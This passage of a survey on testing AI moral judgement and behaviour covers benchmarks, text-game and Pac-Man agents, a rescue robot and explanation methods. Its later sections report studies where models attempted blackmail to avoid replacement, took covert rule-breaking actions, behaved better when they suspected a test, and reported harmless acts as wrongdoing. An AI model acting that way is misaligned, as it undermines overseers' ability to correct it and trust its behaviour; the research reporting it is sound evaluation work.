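Two of the models in the table, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, therefore helped to rewrite the test they were scored on. They don't seem to have favoured themselves over other models, since GPT-5.4 gained slightly more than the average and Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly less. They could still have favoured the way language models generally write.

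The new scores also distinguish less well between models. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scores slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Small models may already reason well about tidy dilemmas, as Zhu and Lazar believe, or the reworded criteria may be too easy to satisfy. One way to find out would be to check whether the experts' deliberately poor answers also score highly under the new criteria.

Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write criteria, as the experts had. On 100 dilemmas, lists by Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89% of the human criteria by weight, although its ordinary answers scored only 71. Zhu and Lazar conclude that open-ended answers don't reveal all of a model's knowledge. But lists by LLaMA 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, covered 86%, while its answers scored 54. Listing many considerations seems easy even for models that use them badly, and Zhu and Lazar accept that organising considerations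 into an argument is a different task.

### Option labels and order

A model's answers to a multiple-choice test can depend on how the options are labelled. Kazuhiro Takemoto (2024) gave several language models Moral Machine cases with two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and asked which was better. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the study with one of the models, LLaMa2-7B-chat, and got almost identical results. When they changed these labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the model nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and most of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

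A model that always picked the second option appeared to have moral preferences only because the program that generated the cases had distributed their features unevenly between the two options. By Oh and Demberg's count, a model that always chose "Case 1" would have seemed to prefer pets to humans, old people to young people and men to women about three times out of four. Ahmad and Takemoto generated their cases by the earlier study's method and reused some of its results, so their figures may have the same fault.

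Oh and Demberg rebuilt the cases so that every feature was equally likely to appear in either position. They then tested 16 versions of the prompt on four open models from 2023 and 2024. Some versions swapped the options or their labels, while others made trivial changes, such as turning "Respond with one word only" into a question. As a control, they added clear cases in which one option killed pedestrians and the other spared them.

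| Model | Same answer to a dilemma in all 16 versions | Correct answer to a clear case in all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMa2-7B-chat | 0% | 4.03% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.01% | 27.35% |
| LLaMa3-8B-Instruct | 1.28% | 22.85% |
| LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct | 12.61% | 64.52% |

Requiring the same answer in all 16 versions is strict. A model that gave its usual answer 90% of the time, independently in each version, would pass for only about 19% of dilemmas (0.9¹⁶). The test also used a setting that adds some randomness, so not every change of answer was due to the prompt.

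The largest model's results are more informative when the two groups differ in only one respect. Oh and Demberg compared its answers to three versions of each such case. When one group was human and the other consisted of pets, the answers disagreed in only 16% of cases on average. When the groups differed only in gender, they disagreed in 70%, close to the 75% expected from coin tosses. The model thus had a fairly stable preference for saving humans and hardly any stable preference about gender. Oh and Demberg's conclusion that it lacks the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas goes further than these results. Having no fixed preference between men and women is arguably a virtue, but it produces inconsistent answers when the model is forced to choose.

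The test also didn't allow for models that declined to choose. LLaMa2-13b-chat usually answered that it couldn't choose between the cases. Oh and Demberg thought this was the ideal response, but they had to exclude the model because they were following the earlier study's method.

These four models are old, so their failure rates shouldn't be applied to current ones. Sensitivity to irrelevant details persists, though. Zhu and Lazar cite 2026 work by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity.

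A tester who asks whether the care robot should wait or notify the doctor can guard against the simplest version of the problem by asking twice, with the options swapped. If the model picks the second option both times, its answers reflect the order of the options rather than a judgement about refusals. A model that passes this test can still judge badly, for example by consistently clearing or consistently blaming the person telling the story. In a study of Reddit users' moral conflicts that MINT Lab summarises, Claude Haiku cleared that person in 87% of cases, while Llama 2 blamed them in 79%.

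### Test items that models have already seen

Popular test items can end up in a model's training text, and fables are an extreme example. Morables describes memorisation as a major limitation because many of its stories and their morals are probably in that text.

The developers therefore altered some of the stories and answer choices. Even strong models did worse on these versions, and some rejected their earlier answers when the choice appeared in a different form. This suggests that the original scores partly reflected shortcuts. The lower scores don't show how much the models had relied on memory, since an altered story may also be harder to understand.

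*MoReBench*'s developers plan to keep half of their 1,000 dilemmas private. This protects the experts' criteria better than the dilemmas, many of which come from question sets that were already public. GPT-4 helped to create one of those sets, DailyDilemmas, so some models may be tested on dilemmas written in a style close to their own. That would be an advantage even for a model that had not seen the answers.

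For the care robot, a hospital could write new cases from its own wards and never publish them. It would have to be careful about sending them to a company's model over the internet, because the company might keep them. Outsiders would also be unable to check the hospital's scores.

### Whether moral scores track general ability

More capable models follow instructions better and misread fewer cases, so their scores on a moral test could rise without any improvement in their moral judgement. Some evidence fits this explanation. Among the open models that Ahmad and Takemoto tested, larger ones matched human preferences more closely. In Oh and Demberg's clear cases with the "Case 1" and "Case 2" labels, average accuracy was 88% to 90% for the two weakest models and over 99% for the largest. Those cases hardly test moral judgement, since any model that understands them should choose to spare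 the pedestrians.

Newer model versions don't always match human preferences better. Ahmad and Takemoto found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was closer to human preferences than Claude 3 Sonnet, but Claude 3.5 Haiku was further from them than Claude 3 Haiku.

*MoReBench* found no clear relationship between scores for thinking traces and results on tests of mathematics, programming, general knowledge and user preference. The correlations were between −0.245 and 0.216, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relationship. The paper concludes that existing tests can't predict moral reasoning.

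That conclusion is too strong for a comparison of 14 models, which could easily miss a moderate correlation. Mixing full traces with summaries would also hide any relationship. Trace length complicates the comparison further. The largest model did not score highest in any of the five model families with several sizes, possibly because smaller models write longer traces and so meet more criteria by chance. When the developers adjusted the scores for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families.

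A model's size and its skill at following instructions probably affect its score on simple verdict tests, but the evidence is unclear for tests that grade its reasoning. A tester could reduce the uncertainty by adding control questions in the same format that require careful reading but no moral judgement, such as when the resident in a case last took his painkiller.

### Burying the facts that matter

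Nearly all of these sets tell the model which facts are important. Kilov and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. They ran two experiments, each with 12 cases, and asked every participant to do five things:

- identify the morally relevant features of the case;
- weigh them;
- give reasons why they matter;
- reach an overall judgement;
- say what further information would help.

The first experiment used published cases, including some from DailyDilemmas and Moral Stories. Six language models and 22 members of the public answered them, with each person answering three. Each case received four to six human answers, and the researchers selected the best one to compare with the models' answers, favouring substantial and persuasive reasons. Another 590 people then judged which answer in each pair was better on each of the five tasks.

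None of the models was significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o was significantly better on four.

For the second experiment, the researchers took 30 cases from an unpublished collection and had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language. An independent moral philosopher then chose the best 12. The cases now mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones. A case like this about the refused dose might describe the man's supper, the football on television, his daughter's visit, a tablet still in its cup at nine and a chart that shows when the last dose will wear off.

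The same six models, 22 more members of the public and 12 professional philosophers answered the new cases. The researchers again picked the best human answer to each case, this time one from each group, and 586 new assessors compared the pairs.

To analyse the comparisons, they used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each participant a strength β. With the public's answers set at 0, the probability that an assessor prefers a system's answer to the public's is 1/(1 + e^(−β)). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's strength at identifying relevant features fell from 0.14 to −0.35, so this probability fell from 53% to 41%. The results for all six models on that task were:

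| Model | Published cases | New cases with buried facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |

Claude and Gemini also became significantly worse than the public at weighing the features. No model differed significantly from the public at giving reasons or reaching a judgement, and Gemini kept an advantage at recognising what further information would help. The models were therefore weak mainly in the early steps, which they largely don't have to do in conventional test cases.

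Kilov and colleagues call the change a striking reversal, and for Claude it was. But the differences are modest, and three of the six models were not significantly worse than the public. Besides burying the relevant facts among irrelevant details, the second experiment used entirely new cases, so the models could no longer rely on having seen them in training, and most of its assessors lived in Britain instead of North America. GPT-4o, which edited the new cases, was among the models that held up best. A cleaner experiment would present the same new cases with and without the irrelevant details.

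The philosophers did no better than the public on any task. Moral expertise may not help with everyday cases of this kind, or the assessors may not have recognised it. If the assessors failed to recognise it, their verdicts on the models are less reliable too.

Despite these doubts, the experiment gives a buyer a good reason to distrust scores from tidy cases. The models it tested are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may have improved. Zhu and Lazar's much more favourable results don't settle whether they have, because those results come from carefully prepared dilemmas. Lazar worked on both projects, and he and Zhu accept that a model could write good criteria and still fail in messier settings.

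### From judgement to action

A high score on a well-designed set of cases supports only the claim that, when someone describes a situation in words and asks about its ethics, the model usually gives a verdict that the chosen people share or an analysis that the chosen experts approve of. The claim is stronger if the tester has swapped the options, used private cases and placed the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. It is enough for some purposes, such as helping a nurse think through a refusal before deciding what to do.

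*MoReBench* provides much weaker evidence about how a robot would act. About 41% of its dilemmas make an AI system the one who has to act, but the model still only writes about them. It doesn't have to detect that a dilemma has begun, keep track of a resident for three hours or choose while another patient is calling. The questions are also plainly about ethics, whereas a robot's instructions might mention only the medicine schedule.

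A system can have either of the two abilities without the other. A model might write a thoughtful answer about autonomy and then, as the robot's controller, send an alert after every refusal because its instructions reward completed doses. A simple dispenser that releases the right tablet and accepts "no" would score nothing on a written test, but it might treat the man well.

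## Testing moral behaviour in simulations, robots and real use

To find out whether the care robot will call the doctor after every refusal, a tester has to let it act and watch. Few teams have done this with physical robots. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two efforts, the Andersons' and Winfield's own, to equip robots with even limited moral principles. Most tests of moral behaviour have used simulations, where mistakes hurt nobody and a program can repeat the same situation thousands of times.

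### Text adventure games

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) tests moral behaviour in 25 text adventures by the 1980s games company Infocom. (Dennis and colleagues mistakenly give the number as fifteen.) The player reads a description of a scene, types a command and earns points for solving puzzles. Over six months, a group of students read more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marked every place where a player could do something morally significant. The test can therefore score any such action, however the player reached it.

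Each mark records whether the action is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder is a 3, theft a 2 and attempted theft a 1. The students marked an action as bad if it had a bad aspect, even if something else might justify it. The main measure, "immorality", adds up the seriousness scores of all the player's harmful actions towards others.

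The degrees are only meant to show which actions are worse, but adding them treats three attempted thefts as equal to one murder. The measure also leaves out good deeds, so a player that did nothing would get a perfect score of 0.

In expert-written walkthroughs of the games, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral, so an agent that learns only from points will learn to act immorally.

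Hendrycks and colleagues tried to prevent this with an "artificial conscience". Their basic agent, CALM, uses one language model to suggest commands and reinforcement learning to estimate the value Q of each. A second language model, trained on the ETHICS dataset, scores how immoral each command sounds. If the score is above a threshold, the program subtracts a large penalty:

Q′ = Q − 10

This effectively bans the command. The results, averaged over all 25 games, were:

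| Player | Immorality | Share of game completed | Immorality per 1% completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 2.75 | 0.88% | 3.12 |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68% | 0.85 |
| CALM with the conscience | 1.90 | 3.64% | 0.52 |
| CALM with access to the students' marks | 0.13 | 3.52% | 0.04 |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% | 0.14 |

The conscience reduced immorality by 39% and hardly affected progress. The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, which doesn't match its tables. Two games, Starcross and Moonmist, account for about half of the reduction, and the agent behaved worse with the conscience in three games.

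The human expert has by far the worst score in the first column, because finishing a game takes many more actions, but scores better than CALM in the last column. A hospital would face the same choice between measures if it compared a robot that handles fifty refusals a day with one that handles five, because the first might send more unnecessary alerts in total but fewer per refusal.

Every agent completed less than 4% of the games on average, so the finding that the conscience does not reduce performance comes from agents that played very poorly.

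In the last version of CALM, better moral judgement led to better behaviour because the program fed the judgement directly into the choice of action. The conscience's language model scored only 63.4% on a hard set of moral questions. When the researchers replaced its judgements with the students' marks, immorality almost disappeared. But the conscience received only the word "I" followed by the command, without the scene, so it would give "I notify the doctor" the same score whether the patient had collapsed or had just asked to be left alone.

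*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a larger successor, MACHIAVELLI, made up of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games. The player picks from a menu instead of typing commands, so agents get much further. GPT-4 labelled over half a million scenes for harms such as deception and for attempts to gain power. The team found some tension between earning points and behaving ethically, although steering the agents with language models improved the trade-off. Using GPT-4 made labelling at this scale possible, but it also built GPT-4's moral mistakes into the scoring.

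### Pac-Man with rules

The arcade game Pac-Man is a much simpler environment, which gives researchers more control. The player wins by eating all the food in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Eating a "power pellet" lets Pac-Man eat the ghosts for extra points for a while. Several teams have added a "vegan" rule that forbids eating ghosts, so following the rule means giving up those points.

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, left the trained agent as it was and added a supervisor. Before each move, the supervisor uses a logic program to work out which moves the rules forbid, and the agent takes the best of the rest. If every move breaks a rule, the supervisor chooses the ones that conflict with the fewest rules. Each row below covers 1,000 games:

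| Agent | Rules | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't tell scared ghosts from dangerous ones | None | 0.067 | 90.5% |
| Hunts scared ghosts | None | 1.74 | 90.9% |
| Hunts scared ghosts | Eat no ghosts | 0.043 | 90.7% |
| Hunts scared ghosts | Eat no ghosts and keep off power pellets | 0 | 13.9% |
| Hunts scared ghosts | Eat no ghosts and stay out of whole areas around the pellets | 0 | 0% |

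With the supervisor, the hunting agent ate almost no ghosts and still won as many games. But the first agent ate nearly as few without any rule, because it ran away from every ghost. It showed moral performance without moral competence, and a tester who only counted the ghosts eaten could easily have mistaken this for restraint.

Behaviour also can't show which rule an agent is following. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) gave Pac-Man a duty to be benevolent and defined eating a ghost as not benevolent. Pac-Man behaved exactly as it had under a plain ban on eating ghosts.

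The two most cautious sets of rules produced no violations but very few wins. A benchmark that counted only violations would rank them first, and it would also give a perfect score to a care robot that never entered the resident's room.

Watching the agent also revealed a violation that checking its rules would have missed. In one version, Pac-Man was allowed to eat orange ghosts but not blue ones. It still ate a blue ghost when both moved onto a power pellet at the same moment, because the game made the ghost scared, and therefore edible, before resolving the collision. The rules had not forbidden any of Pac-Man's available moves when it chose. Similarly, the care robot could follow its policy when setting off to remind a resident, but still wake him because he had fallen asleep while it was on the way.

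Neufeld and colleagues allowed Pac-Man to eat any ghost for the rest of the game once it had broken the vegan rule. This small change had a larger effect than expected. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man broke the rule 55 times and ate 97 ghosts, compared with about 43 ghosts under the plain rule. They explain that the agent learned from the extra points and so got into more situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost. The same could happen with a robot that learns, if its policy lets it remind a resident freely once it has overridden his refusal.

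### When rules conflict

More recent work builds the rules into training. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) wrote a logical formula for each way of breaking a rule and deducted points whenever the agent's behaviour matched a formula. With the vegan rule alone, violations fell from about 3.7 per game to less than 0.01.

They then added a conflicting duty to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, and gave it priority. Two standard learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, produced very different agents:

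| Algorithm | Games in which it failed to eat a ghost in time | Violations of the vegan rule per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 41% | 0.09 | 18% |
| PPO | 4% | 1.03 | 82% |

PPO did roughly what the researchers wanted, while DQN mostly obeyed the less important rule and lost. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DQN because the researchers tuned the penalties for PPO and then reused them for DQN. A hospital that gave two suppliers the same written policy could still receive robots that make opposite trade-offs.

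The researchers also explain why they don't always put the most important rule first. A driverless car whose top priority is to avoid collisions would never leave the garage, because every journey carries some risk. They instead choose penalties by a total score:

total = (average points ÷ maximum points) + Σ b^rank × compliance

Compliance with each rule ranges from 0 to 1, and more important rules have higher ranks. When b is 10, a rule counts ten times as much as the rule one rank below it. Choosing b is a moral decision, because in one experiment larger values led to slightly fewer violations of the top rule but many more of the other rule.

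### Why results rarely transfer

Pac-Man is one of the few moral environments that several teams have used. In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues' supervised agents ate 0.02 or 0.043 ghosts per game, depending on their training, compared with 0.03 for an earlier team's agent that had learned the "vegan" rule against eating ghosts. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) then used the 2022 results as the benchmark for a different logic. By contrast, Dennis and colleagues know of no outside team that uses the Infocom games or the smart-grid benchmarks that Scheirlinck and colleagues built.

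Even results from Pac-Man are hard to compare over time. Without rules, the 2026 agents ate about twice as many ghosts per game as the hunting agent of 2022, so a fall to 0.01 and a fall to 0.043 start from different baselines.

*Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) uses a smart grid in which agents both produce and consume electricity. At each step, an agent chooses six numbers that determine quantities such as how much energy it consumes and buys. It earns rewards for meeting its needs, keeping comfort equal among the agents and not consuming too much. In *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (2021), Chaput, Duval and colleagues used separate agents to judge the learning agents' behaviour, and found that the learners adapted when the judges' rules changed.

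A Pac-Man agent can't take this test, because it only chooses among five moves and can't buy electricity. The scores also measure different things. A program can count the ghosts an agent eats, but inequality of comfort is a matter of degree and may result from many agents' choices, none of which is wrong by itself.

Researchers can use a method in a new environment even if they can't transfer the agent, but the results may differ. The artificial conscience reduced immorality by 75% in the Infocom game Lurking Horror but increased it by 36% in Cutthroats, even though both games have the same publisher, type of commands and marking scheme. A hospital ward differs from either game far more than the games differ from each other.

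### A robot that had to choose whom to rescue

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, tested their ideas with small wheeled robots. One robot played a human and headed straight for a "hole", which was a marked area of the floor. A second robot simulated the consequences of each action it could take. If every action would leave the human equally safe, the second robot chose one that was safe for itself. Otherwise it chose the action that was safest for the human.

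The ethical robot left its route, drove into the other's path and made it turn away. In his blog post, Winfield (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, reports that this worked every time. The researchers then added a second "human", so that two were heading for the hole at about the same time. The results of 33 runs were:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Rescued both | 3 |
| Rescued one | 16 |
| Rescued neither | 14 |

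The robot had time to rescue at least one. But it sometimes did what Winfield calls dithering. It started towards one, detected the other and changed direction, and the delay meant it reached neither.

The researchers had deliberately given the robot no rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists should write such a rule. That is reasonable for the question of whom to save, but the 14 complete failures happened simply because the robot didn't stick to a choice. A reader of the blog pointed out that Asimov's fictional robots choose at random in such cases and then carry on without hesitation. We don't need a moral theory to conclude that this would have been better.

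A care robot could fail in the same way if two patients at opposite ends of a corridor refused medicine. A written dilemma would probably not reveal the fault, because it involves one choice at one moment, whereas the robot had to keep to its choice while the situation changed.

These trials were also easier than a real rescue in that the researchers told the robot where the hole was, so it didn't have to recognise the danger. They presented the work as a proof of principle and did not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* suggests the suitably limited claim that such a robot is "capable of attending to one kind of moral consideration".

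### Language models that judge one way and act another

A tester can directly compare a language model's judgement with its actions. She first describes a refusal and asks the model whether the robot should notify the doctor. Then she has the model act as the robot's controller, gives it the same facts along with the controller's usual instructions and tools, and records what it does.

She has to compare the answers case by case. Suppose the model judges 90 of a hundred refusals correctly and acts correctly in 75. The difference is 15, but the two could disagree more often than that:

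| | Acts correctly | Acts wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Judges correctly | 70 | 20 |
| Judges wrongly | 5 | 5 |

Here the model's actions differ from its judgements in 25 cases. In 20 of them, it fails to do what it would recommend, and more training in moral judgement might not help.

*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) tests language models in a situation where acting ethically puts them at a disadvantage. Four agents have to survive for 13 turns. They can draw between 0.5 and 5 units of energy per turn from a shared battery, or go to a particular location and take 10 units from a forbidden power grid. The instructions state that the grid powers hospitals and homes and that tapping it is a major ethical violation, so an agent that taps it can't have overlooked the moral problem.

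This isolates action from judgement, but it is artificial because the only goal the testers state for the agents is survival, which competes with ethics. A care robot's instructions are more likely to mention a medicine schedule and leave out ethics.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) used a more natural setting, with models handling a fictional company's e-mail. A model could discover that an executive planned to replace it and that he had a secret it could use against him. In the main version, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Some models wrote that blackmail was unethical, a judgement that would have earned credit on a written test, and then attempted it anyway.

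These rates are high because the designers deliberately gave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. They show that a model can act against a judgement it has just written down, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use when it published the study.

### Automated behavioural audits

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, so laboratories have begun to use language models as testers. In Anthropic's auditing tool Petri, released in October 2025, a person writes a short description of a situation. One model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the tools available to the model being tested, changing its approach as the conversation develops. Another model reads the transcript and scores it for behaviour such as deception. In a pilot, Anthropic tested 14 models using 111 such descriptions.

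The description for the care robot might be of a resident who refuses a painkiller and a relative who urges the robot to insist. The auditor could try a polite relative, an angry one and one who claims to be a nurse, which might reveal a weakness that a fixed list of cases would miss. But because each conversation develops differently, two robots don't face exactly the same test. The scores also depend on the judging model's moral views.

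In the pilot, Anthropic gave models the chance to report wrongdoing by the organisation they worked for. Some models reported it even when the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. They seem to have reacted to the resemblance to a scandal rather than to any harm. If the tests had included only serious wrongdoing, the same behaviour might have looked like integrity.

### Models that recognise a test

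Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters if the model then behaves differently, just as a driver may be more careful during a driving test.

Researchers can measure whether models recognise tests by asking them. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. They asked models how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83. For a randomly chosen test and real conversation, it would give the test the higher rating 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

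A model may recognise a test when asked but never consider the possibility unprompted. Researchers therefore also look for remarks about being tested in the reasoning that models write before acting. Anthropic found such remarks in about 13% of the transcripts from its automated audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025. This method misses cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't write that down.

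In one version of the experiment in *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test.

If a model recognises a test with probability p, and misbehaves at rate a when it does and rate b when it doesn't, the test will measure:

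measured rate = p × a + (1 − p) × b

With the rates above, if a model recognised nine out of ten tests as tests, the tester would measure a rate of 0.9 × 6.5% + 0.1 × 55.1%, or about 11%. In real use, where the model rightly believed the situation was real, the rate could be 55%. The tester would have underestimated the problem by a factor of five, and running more of the same tests wouldn't help.

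This calculation assumes that recognising the test causes the better behaviour. The runs in which the model suspected a test might have differed in some other way. Apollo Research and OpenAI (2025) addressed this question in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models to consider written principles against secretly breaking rules or hiding information, and then measured how often the models took such covert actions:

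| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

The models' reasoning often included statements that they might be in a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen this awareness, and more common when they weakened it. Part of the apparent improvement after training may therefore come from awareness of being tested. The training may still have worked well, but the rates measured after it can't be taken as rates for real use.

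These models are now a year or more old, and newer ones will have different rates. The problem will remain as models become more capable, because a more capable model should generally be better at spotting an unrealistic ward.

Evaluation awareness hardly affects simpler machines. The Pac-Man agents had no concept of a test. A care robot with fixed rules will also behave the same in a test and on the ward if it receives the same input. For a robot controlled by a language model, a tester can try to make the simulated ward more realistic, for example by using real schedules and including the hours when nothing happens. She could also tell the robot in its instructions that it is being tested and check whether its behaviour changes. If it does, she has reason to distrust the original result.

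### Evidence from real use

Observing a system in real use largely avoids this problem. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) sampled 700,000 of users' conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 that involved more than a request for facts, and used a language model to identify 3,307 values that Claude expressed in them. The most common values related to being helpful, professional and clear.

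Some values depended on the subject. Claude tended to mention healthy boundaries when people asked for relationship advice, and historical accuracy when they asked about disputed events. Claude strongly supported the user's own values in 28.2% of the conversations, reframed them in 6.6% and strongly resisted them in 3.0%.

A fixed set of cases can't provide this kind of information, because nobody knows in advance what people will ask. The team also found a few small groups of conversations in which Claude expressed values such as dominance, probably because users had bypassed its safeguards. Such cases can alert testers to problems they hadn't considered.

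The 3% figure doesn't show whether Claude was right to resist those users. It may have resisted mostly harmless requests, or complied with many harmful ones. Someone would have to judge a sample of the conversations to find out, and people disagree about the correct answers. The language model that identified the values was also a version of Claude, so it might have missed some of its own faults. The values that a chatbot expresses in text are also only indirect evidence of what it would do with a robot's tools.

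Testing in real use has its own problems. Hospitals have different patients, so one robot may send fewer alerts than another only because its patients refuse less often. Researchers can't rerun an evening to see what would have happened if the robot had waited. They may also discover a fault only after the robot has harmed someone.

For these reasons a hospital would still want tests before it buys a robot, even though tests cover only the situations that someone thought to include. Winfield and colleagues' robot succeeded in every run until they added a second "human", and then it failed completely in 14 of 33 runs. On a ward, a second patient would need help sooner or later, but if the researchers had stopped after the first experiment, as they nearly did, they would have had no reason to expect these failures.

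## Testing explanation methods against known answers

Two explanation methods can disagree about why the care robot's network notified the doctor. One might rank the patient's pain as the main reason, while the other ranks the darkness outside. If the patient's daughter sees both explanations, she has no way to choose between them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often this happens and what people do about it.

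### How much the methods disagree

In interviews with 25 data scientists at American companies, 22 said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought comparing the raw numbers was pointless, because different methods use different scales. They instead compared the top features, their order, and whether each pushed the output up or down.

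Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Suppose one method lists pain (+), darkness (+) and time since the refusal (−) as the top features for an alert, in that order, and another lists pain (+), time (+) and darkness (+). The two lists would score as follows:

| Measure | What it captures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that are in both lists | 1 |
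| Rank agreement | Share that are also in the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share that are in both lists with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of features that are in the same order | 0.67 |

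The researchers then compared six methods on criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. For news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

Feature agreement on the criminal records looked better, but the researchers compared the top five of seven features. Two such lists must share at least three features, and two random lists would share 71% of their features on average.

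For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME, which fits a simple model to altered copies of the input, and KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP's averages. It was 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the model's slope over noisy copies of the input. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the first pair scored whole regions of a photograph and the second pair scored single pixels.

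Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting charts to people who work with explanations and asked which chart they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

### One model, two correct answers

Methods can disagree even if none of them has made a mistake. Let x₁ be 1 if the patient's chart predicts pain and x₂ be 1 if he says he is in pain, and suppose the robot's alert score is:

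f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1)

Either sign of pain is enough for a full score of 1. For this patient both are present, and the baseline is a patient with neither. Four common methods give these attributions:

| Method | Calculation for x₁ | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (remove one feature) | f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 1 − 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | The sum is 2, so a small change has no effect | 0 | 0 |
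| Shapley values (the averages behind SHAP) | Adding x₁ first raises the score by 1, adding it second by 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | As both rise together from 0 to 1, the slope is 1 for half the path and then 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A nurse who wants to know whether the robot would have sent the alert without the chart needs the first answer, which is that it would have. The half-and-half answer is better if the daughter wants to know why her father's score differs from that of a patient with no signs of pain. She would be badly misled if she took the zeros to mean that pain played no part.

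*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that the most commonly reported disagreements are between methods that compute different quantities and so should not be expected to agree. It recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, and then comparing how they treat missing features. A method is unstable only if it ranks features differently across runs with the same settings.

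A method's settings can affect an explanation as much as the choice of method. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out that the baseline can have a strong effect. In the example, Shapley values would also be 0 and 0 if the baseline were a patient who says he is in pain but whose chart predicts none. *GRANITE* (2026) adds that two explanations can differ even over a feature that the model only multiplies by a constant, if that feature tends to occur with others.

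This explains some of the disagreement but doesn't help much in determining whether a particular method works. Nobody can find the right attributions for a network with millions of parameters just by inspecting it, so researchers first looked for tests that don't require knowing the correct answer.

### Deleting features and watching the output

In a deletion test, a program removes features in the order an explanation ranked them. If the output falls quickly, the explanation scores well. But a photograph with grey holes in it is unlike any image the network was trained on, so the output may fall because the picture is strange.

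Infidelity is a related metric that Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. It uses the attributions to predict how much the output will change when the input changes, and averages the squared error:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

The tester has to decide which changes to make, and in the example this determines which explanation wins:

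| Change to the input | Infidelity of (0, 0) | Infidelity of (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature | 0 | 0.25 |
| Remove both features | 1 | 0 |
| Each of the three possible removals, equally often | 0.33 | 0.17 |

For instance, removing both features lowers the score from 1 to 0. The half-and-half explanation predicts this drop exactly, while the all-zero explanation predicts no change.

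In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to solve the problem of strange inputs with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They removed the pixels rated most important from every image in a dataset, trained a new network on what was left, and measured its accuracy. If accuracy fell, the pixels must have contained useful information. They trained each network five times to allow for chance.

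"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested ROAR (remove and retrain) on artificial data where the informative features were known. Removing the uninformative features first left the retrained model's accuracy intact until 75% of all features were gone and only informative ones remained. On real images, many popular explanation methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

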